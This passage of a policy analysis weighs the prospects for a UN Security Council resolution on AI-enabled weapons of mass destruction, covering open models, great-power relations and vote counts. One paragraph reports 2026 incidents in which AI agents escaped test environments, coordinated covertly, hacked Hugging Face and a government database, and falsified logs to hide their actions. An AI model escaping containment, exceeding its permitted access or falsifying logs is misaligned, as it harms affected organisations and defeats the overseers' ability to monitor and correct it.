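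The companies also disagree about competition. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks and other critics argue closed developers could use safety rules to keep rivals out. Anthropic would benefit if open models became harder to publish, and Nvidia benefits when more companies need chips to run open models. But commercial interest does not explain everyone's position, since Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed the letter even though they sell mostly closed models.

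A contributor to Just Security adds that if the United States shut down its own open models, other countries would build on Chinese ones. This is a strong objection to a ban by one country, but a much weaker one to a rule that also binds China, which is the main attraction of using the Council. Amodei opposes banning open models and has asked for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He said the tests would have to be global and thought China might agree, because preventing AI-made biological weapons is in its interest too.

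Much of this disagreement is about the burden of proof. The letter's signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that developers should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks. The signatories' rule seems right for most models, because the harm is small and the public benefit is obvious. But for the few models that might help an attacker with a pandemic virus, the harm might not be demonstrated until an attack has happened. A resolution limited to weapons of mass destruction could apply the stricter rule only to those models, if governments could agree on which they were.

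### What survives an open release

An open release affects the four obligations very differently.

| Obligation | What still works after release | What no longer works |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse offence | Prosecuting anyone who uses the model to seek a weapon | Relying on the developer to notice and report the attempt |
| Developer safeguards duty | The effect of removing dangerous data before release, at least in part | Refusals that users cannot remove, monitoring, closing accounts |
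| Release control | Restricting the next, more capable model | Restricting copies that people already have |
| International inspection | Testing the published model | Checking who uses it and how |

Open-weight models would weaken the misuse offence least, because it applies to the person, whatever model they use. Police would find fewer clues, though, because no AI company would hold a record of the person's conversations with the model. They might still learn of a plot from an informant, a suspicious order of chemicals or a DNA supplier that screens its customers.

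A safeguards duty would have to define who counts as the developer. Two days after the American order against Anthropic, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Lawfare. Alibaba might have tested the original, but Rio could have changed its behaviour. Requiring every organisation that adapts a model to repeat the tests would probably stop small ones from publishing, but exempting them all would let a company evade the duty by starting from someone else's model. The sponsor could apply the duty to these organisations only when their changes add weapons-related capability or remove a safeguard.

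Open models are easier to inspect than closed ones, since Britain's institute or a UN body could download Kimi K3 and test it without asking Beijing. But the inspectors would be too late to prevent the release, and they could not tell from the published weights whether the company had a more dangerous version in its laboratory.

Release control is the only obligation that could stop a dangerous open model from spreading, but if even one country failed to enforce it, developers there could still supply the world. Few countries have companies that can train a model near the frontier, so the control would depend mainly on enforcement by China and the United States, along with France and a few others. China, the United States and France can each veto the resolution.

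## The conditions of 2004 compared with those of 2026

Six conditions seem to have helped the five permanent members agree on Resolution 1540: a shared non-State enemy, the exposure of the Khan network, an American sponsor, a light burden on themselves, a gap in existing law, and workable relations with one another. In December 2026 they still share the enemy, and three of the five are on better terms than they have been for years. There is no American sponsor, and no incident involving AI has had the effect that the Khan affair had. The burden on the five and the legal gap to be filled both depend on what a draft would require, and the least burdensome duty would fill the smallest gap.

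### The shared enemy

All five governments still fear terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and each has commented on terrorists' use of new technology. The most useful recent statement for a sponsor came from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who led the preparatory talks on AI with China. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, he said future discussions between the two countries could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-State actors.

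By 2004, Al Qaeda had killed thousands of people and said it wanted nuclear weapons. In 2026, no comparable group is known to be building a weapon with the help of AI, so a resolution's sponsor would be asking the Council to act against one that may not exist yet.

Terrorism is also only one of several fears about AI. Bessent mentioned uncontrollable AI agents in the same remarks. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the Secretary-General named runaway AI as one of three existential threats days before the General Assembly's session opened in September 2026. The Center also reports that 128 of the 194 statements in that month's debate mentioned AI, compared with five statements four years earlier, and that the main concerns were control, accountability and fair access. At Latvia's debate in November, Pakistan asked for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons and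 said that nobody should use AI to target nuclear command systems, Anews reported. Only governments could meet those requests. A sponsor would find plenty of support for action on AI, but would have to keep these other concerns from displacing terrorism in the draft.

### Did the incidents of 2026 do what the Khan affair did?

The negotiators of 2004 were already working on a draft resolution when the Khan network was exposed. The exposure gave them evidence of nuclear smuggling, in the form of a confession and centrifuge parts found in a ship's hold.

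The AI incidents of 2026 were of a different kind. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs. On the day of France's Council meeting in September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Anthropic's models had also entered other organisations' computers during tests.

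These incidents did get ministers' attention and gave France a reason to convene the Council. The UN's scientific panel published an account of the Hugging Face attack as the General Assembly opened. The incidents also made the need for a channel for reporting AI incidents seem obvious.

But the incidents involved no terrorists or weapons, and nobody was trying to obtain a nerve agent or a pathogen, so a misuse offence would not have covered any of them. A prosecutor probably could not treat an AI agent as an "individual or entity" under Resolution 1540. The incidents are better evidence for requiring developers to contain and secure their models, a heavier obligation that Washington would be more likely to veto.

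The Khan affair weakened Pakistan, an elected member that was resisting the 2004 resolution and had no veto. The AI incidents embarrassed the United States, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so a resolution that cited these incidents would look like criticism of a permanent member. Russia vetoed the 2024 draft on weapons in space because it saw itself as the target, and the United States could easily react the same way.

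A closer parallel is a case from January 2025, when a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. He had used a commercial model to plan an attack, as a misuse offence would require, but his fuel and fireworks were nowhere near a weapon of mass destruction. If police found a half-made pathogen and a record of the AI conversations behind it, the discovery might build support for an AI resolution, as the ship's cargo did for Resolution 1540. An open-weight model, however, might leave no such record.

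### The missing sponsor

The United States shows no sign of wanting to write the draft. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump again opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But he said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management.

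Britain or France could draft the resolution instead of the United States, but would find it much harder to persuade the other permanent members. In 2004 the United States spent months winning over the other four, and was able to because they knew it badly wanted the resolution and would remember who had helped. A British or French sponsor would have less to offer, and would need to use much of it to win over the United States.

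American politics could change this. Trump's party lost control of Congress in the November elections, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). If the new Congress passed a law requiring developers to test their models and Trump signed it, American companies would have a reason to want their foreign competitors held to the same requirement. The United States was in that position on export controls in 2004. So far, though, Trump has signed only a voluntary accord, and he may prefer to go no further.

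### What the vote on nuclear command says about cost

The five permanent members gave up little under Resolution 1540 because it did not restrict their arsenals. A vote in the UN General Assembly suggests that they would insist on the same exemption for AI. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to adopt Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands that humans keep control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including those that use AI.

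France, Russia, Britain and the United States were among the nine states that voted against the text, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China was not among them, but RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the text or abstained, so China must have abstained. The Assembly voted on two other texts on military AI the same day.

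| General Assembly text, 1 December 2025 | United States | Russia | China | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear command (118–9–44) | Against | Against | Abstained | Against | Against |
| AI in the military domain (167–5–5) | Against | Against | For | For | For |
| Autonomous weapons (164–6–7) | Against | Against | Abstained | For | For |

The UN's account lists only the states that opposed or abstained, so the "For" entries are based on the assumption that the other permanent members took part in the vote.

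Britain and France could accept Assembly resolutions on military uses of AI, but they joined the United States and Russia in opposing the one on nuclear command. Britain, France and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed on the same point in November 2024, so the principle is very unlikely to have been the problem. The four opponents may have disliked the text's scope, since it covered whole command and communications systems and not only the decision to launch. They probably also disliked having the Assembly supervise the subject at all. They voted against a non-binding request to do roughly what at least three of them had already promised, and none of them would accept a binding resolution covering the same systems.

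Exempting the arsenals from a misuse offence would be easy, because the 2004 definition of a non-State actor already does so. Exempting them from a safeguards duty would be harder. In 2004 a defence laboratory and a commercial chemical plant were usually separate places, but a ministry and a student may now use the same AI model. Suppose a developer trains its public model to refuse questions about pathogens, then gives the army a version that answers them for research on vaccines and detectors. The resolution would have to permit this, and specify whether the developer must protect the army's version against theft and whether anyone outside the government could ask about it. All five permanent members would want broad exemptions for themselves, and each exemption would leave another model outside the rules.

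The other burdens would fall unevenly. French law already imposes most of a safeguards duty, Chinese law imposes part of one, and Britain and the United States would need new statutes.

### A smaller gap in the law

In 2004, Resolution 1540 closed most of the gap that treaties had left, so a new resolution that only criminalised the misuse of AI would add very little.

The remaining gap concerns the companies that build the models. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the American and Chinese governments would both need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents before the two governments could report those incidents to each other. If he is right, even the two leading countries lack the basic rules that a safeguards duty would require. That strengthens the case for the duty, but it also means that every permanent member except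 France would have to create such rules.

The argument that a treaty would take too long is more convincing in 2026 than it was in 2004, when it was one reason Algeria and Brazil accepted lawmaking by the Council. Treaty bodies have since become slower. The 2026 conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes. In November, a conference on autonomous weapons produced only a pledge to keep discussing possible rules for two more years, although around 100 countries had backed regulation. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed regulation. A sponsor could cite both conferences in response to any suggestion to leave AI and weapons of mass destruction to a treaty.

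### Relations among three of the five

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. The Korea Times reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing nuclear proliferation but set no timetable, and that China's foreign minister expected officials to keep coordinating. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply.

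The declaration has little substance, but it shows that the three permanent members whose agreement is most in doubt can agree on a text about proliferation. In 2004 the five needed relations good enough to exchange drafts for several months, and relations among these three appear to be that good.

Britain and France were not at the Shenzhen summit. European leaders, angry at being excluded, met in Berlin the same day to show their support for Ukraine. So the two governments most likely to draft an AI resolution had no part in the talks among the three whose votes they would need. If they circulated a text in early 2027, Trump, Xi and Putin might each see it as a European attempt to get back into the talks.

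China and the United States also have a dispute about AI. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The negotiators of 2004 could mostly keep their quarrel over Iraq out of the talks, but chips would be much harder to keep out of a negotiation on AI. China would check every clause about transfers for language that could cover them.

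### The US–China channel: a first step or a substitute?

In Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). China's foreign ministry confirmed both agreements. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reported that the White House set no date for the channel to open and did not explain which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

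In November, Bessent said that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents, and that the two governments expected to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting but described no particular safety mechanism. Neither government appears to have announced by early December that the November round had taken place. There is some reason for doubt, because American and Chinese officials also discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 and never held a second round.

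The experts VOA interviewed expected little more than a system for the two sides to notify each other of incidents. Triolo said a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would also include deliberate attacks that use AI, the only category that would cover a terrorist attack with a pathogen.

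The channel could still help prepare a Council text. If American and Chinese officials compared their tests for biological risk, they might agree on what counts as a dangerous result, which is the hardest thing to write into a safeguards duty. Such a duty would also include reporting rules for companies, which Triolo thinks the channel needs. In 2004 the United States and Britain drafted the text together before showing it to the other three, and Washington and Beijing could do the same. China sees no conflict between the two routes. Its foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and in the same answer asked for the UN to play the central role.

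The reasons to expect the channel to replace a text are stronger, at least while Trump is president. The channel lets both governments show that they are managing the danger without accepting a duty that a court or a UN committee could examine. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

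A hotline between Washington and Beijing cannot make a third country outlaw anything. If a group in a country with weak laws were using a downloaded model to work on a toxin, Washington could warn Beijing about it, but neither could make that country pass a law under which the group could be arrested. The hotline is therefore a fairly good substitute for safeguards and inspection between the two leading AI powers, but a poor one for a misuse offence, which is supposed to apply everywhere.

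### What could win an abstention

A sponsor can get a resolution past a reluctant permanent member by making abstention more attractive than a veto. A recent example is Resolution 2803 of November 2025, which endorsed Trump's plan for Gaza and authorised an international force there. Russia had circulated a rival draft, and both Russia and China complained about the American text, but they abstained and it passed with thirteen votes. They seem to have abstained mainly because the Palestinian Authority and leading Arab governments supported the text, so a veto would have angered the people whom Russia and China claimed to be defending. The resolution also gave the force a mandate that ends in December 2027 and required regular reports to the Council.

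Large developing countries would be the equivalent supporters for an AI resolution. Brazil, Egypt, India and Qatar voted with China for Russia's AI draft in the General Assembly's Second Committee in November 2026, according to a TASS report. If several of them publicly asked the Council to adopt a text on terrorists and biological weapons, Russia could hardly claim to be vetoing it on behalf of the developing world. India and Brazil would need persuading first, because both complained in 2004 that the Council was making law.

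The United States sponsored Resolution 2803 but probably would not sponsor an AI resolution. Germany's April 2019 draft resolution on sexual violence in war is a better guide to winning American support. Trump's first administration threatened to veto it. Germany removed a reference to reproductive health and dropped a proposed monitoring group, which Russia and China had also opposed. The Council then adopted the text as Resolution 2467, with the United States voting in favor and Russia and China abstaining.

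**A narrower scope** would help most with the United States and Russia. A draft that mentioned AI only as one means of obtaining these weapons would also leave little room to argue over whether to write "artificial intelligence" or Trump's "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The sponsor could also limit the draft to biological and chemical weapons, which most of the evidence concerns, to avoid the nuclear systems that the five permanent members protected in December 2025.

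Russia would care most about leaving out any new monitoring body. States could report on the new duty in the national reports they already send to the 1540 Committee. Nobody would check those reports very closely, as is the case now.

China would want a clause on peaceful uses, but it would be hard to write one that the United States could accept so soon after the new chip rules. A sentence condemning undue restrictions would lose the American vote. The sponsor might instead write that the resolution authorises no trade restriction that a state could not already impose. China could then say that the United States had gained no new excuse for restricting trade, and the United States would keep all its existing controls.

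**An expiry date** is useful because a permanent duty is very hard to repeal, since ending it would take a new resolution that any one of the five could veto. A member that fears being stuck with a bad rule could accept a five-year safeguards duty more easily than a permanent one, and the tests that developers use will probably be out of date by then anyway. An expiry date makes less sense for a misuse offence, because few parliaments would bother to create a crime that the Council might stop requiring.

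The Council could also begin with a non-binding statement. In January 1992, at the Council's first summit, its members declared in a presidential statement that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was a threat to international peace and security. Resolution 1540 cited that statement in 2004. The sponsor of a later resolution on AI could cite a similar statement, but all fifteen members would have to agree to it, and a government that wanted to delay could argue that the statement was enough.

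The comprehensive review of Resolution 1540, due before December 2027, would give governments a chance to raise AI under an agenda item that Russia already accepts. There is some encouragement in the review before last, which ended in 2016 with the Council unanimously adopting Resolution 2325, although the committee's mandate still had more than four years to run. That resolution mostly urged states to carry out their existing duties better. In the review that followed, states had trouble even agreeing on how to mention new technologies, so a sponsor might do well to get a single sentence on AI into the 2027 report and use it in a draft resolution the following year.

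An AI-enabled attack would change the politics faster than any concession. The Council adopted Resolution 1373 on terrorism seventeen days after 11 September 2001. By contrast, it passed no general law on terrorists and chemical weapons until nine years after the Aum Shinrikyo sect released sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Much would depend on whose model the attackers had used. If they had used a Chinese open-weight model, Washington might demand controls that Beijing would veto, and their positions could easily be reversed if the model was American. A sponsor with a modest draft ready would have a better chance in the first weeks than one who started writing after the attack.

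### Counting votes on the Council of 2027

Five elected members leave the Council at the end of 2026. Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, and Zimbabwe replace them, according to Star-Telegram (2026). Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia and Liberia stay until the end of 2027.

Suppose Britain, France and China vote for a misuse offence while the United States and Russia abstain. The sponsor then needs votes from six of the ten elected members. Austria, Latvia and Portugal belong to the European Union and would probably support a British or French text, and Bahrain has signed the Paris Call. The sponsor would need two more votes from the other six, which should be possible for a measure against terrorists.

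If China abstained as well, the sponsor would need three of those six votes. Kyrgyzstan is a military ally of Russia and borders China, and Zimbabwe is on good terms with both, so either might prefer to abstain with them. If both did, the sponsor would need three of the remaining four members, which are Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, and Trinidad and Tobago.

These governments would probably ask for help in return. In the Second Committee vote, Zambia abstained on Russia's draft because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Global Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Liberia or the Democratic Republic of the Congo could raise a similar objection to a resolution that required new laws but offered no help with the police and laboratories needed to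 enforce them. A funded assistance programme might win their votes more reliably than another change to the wording.
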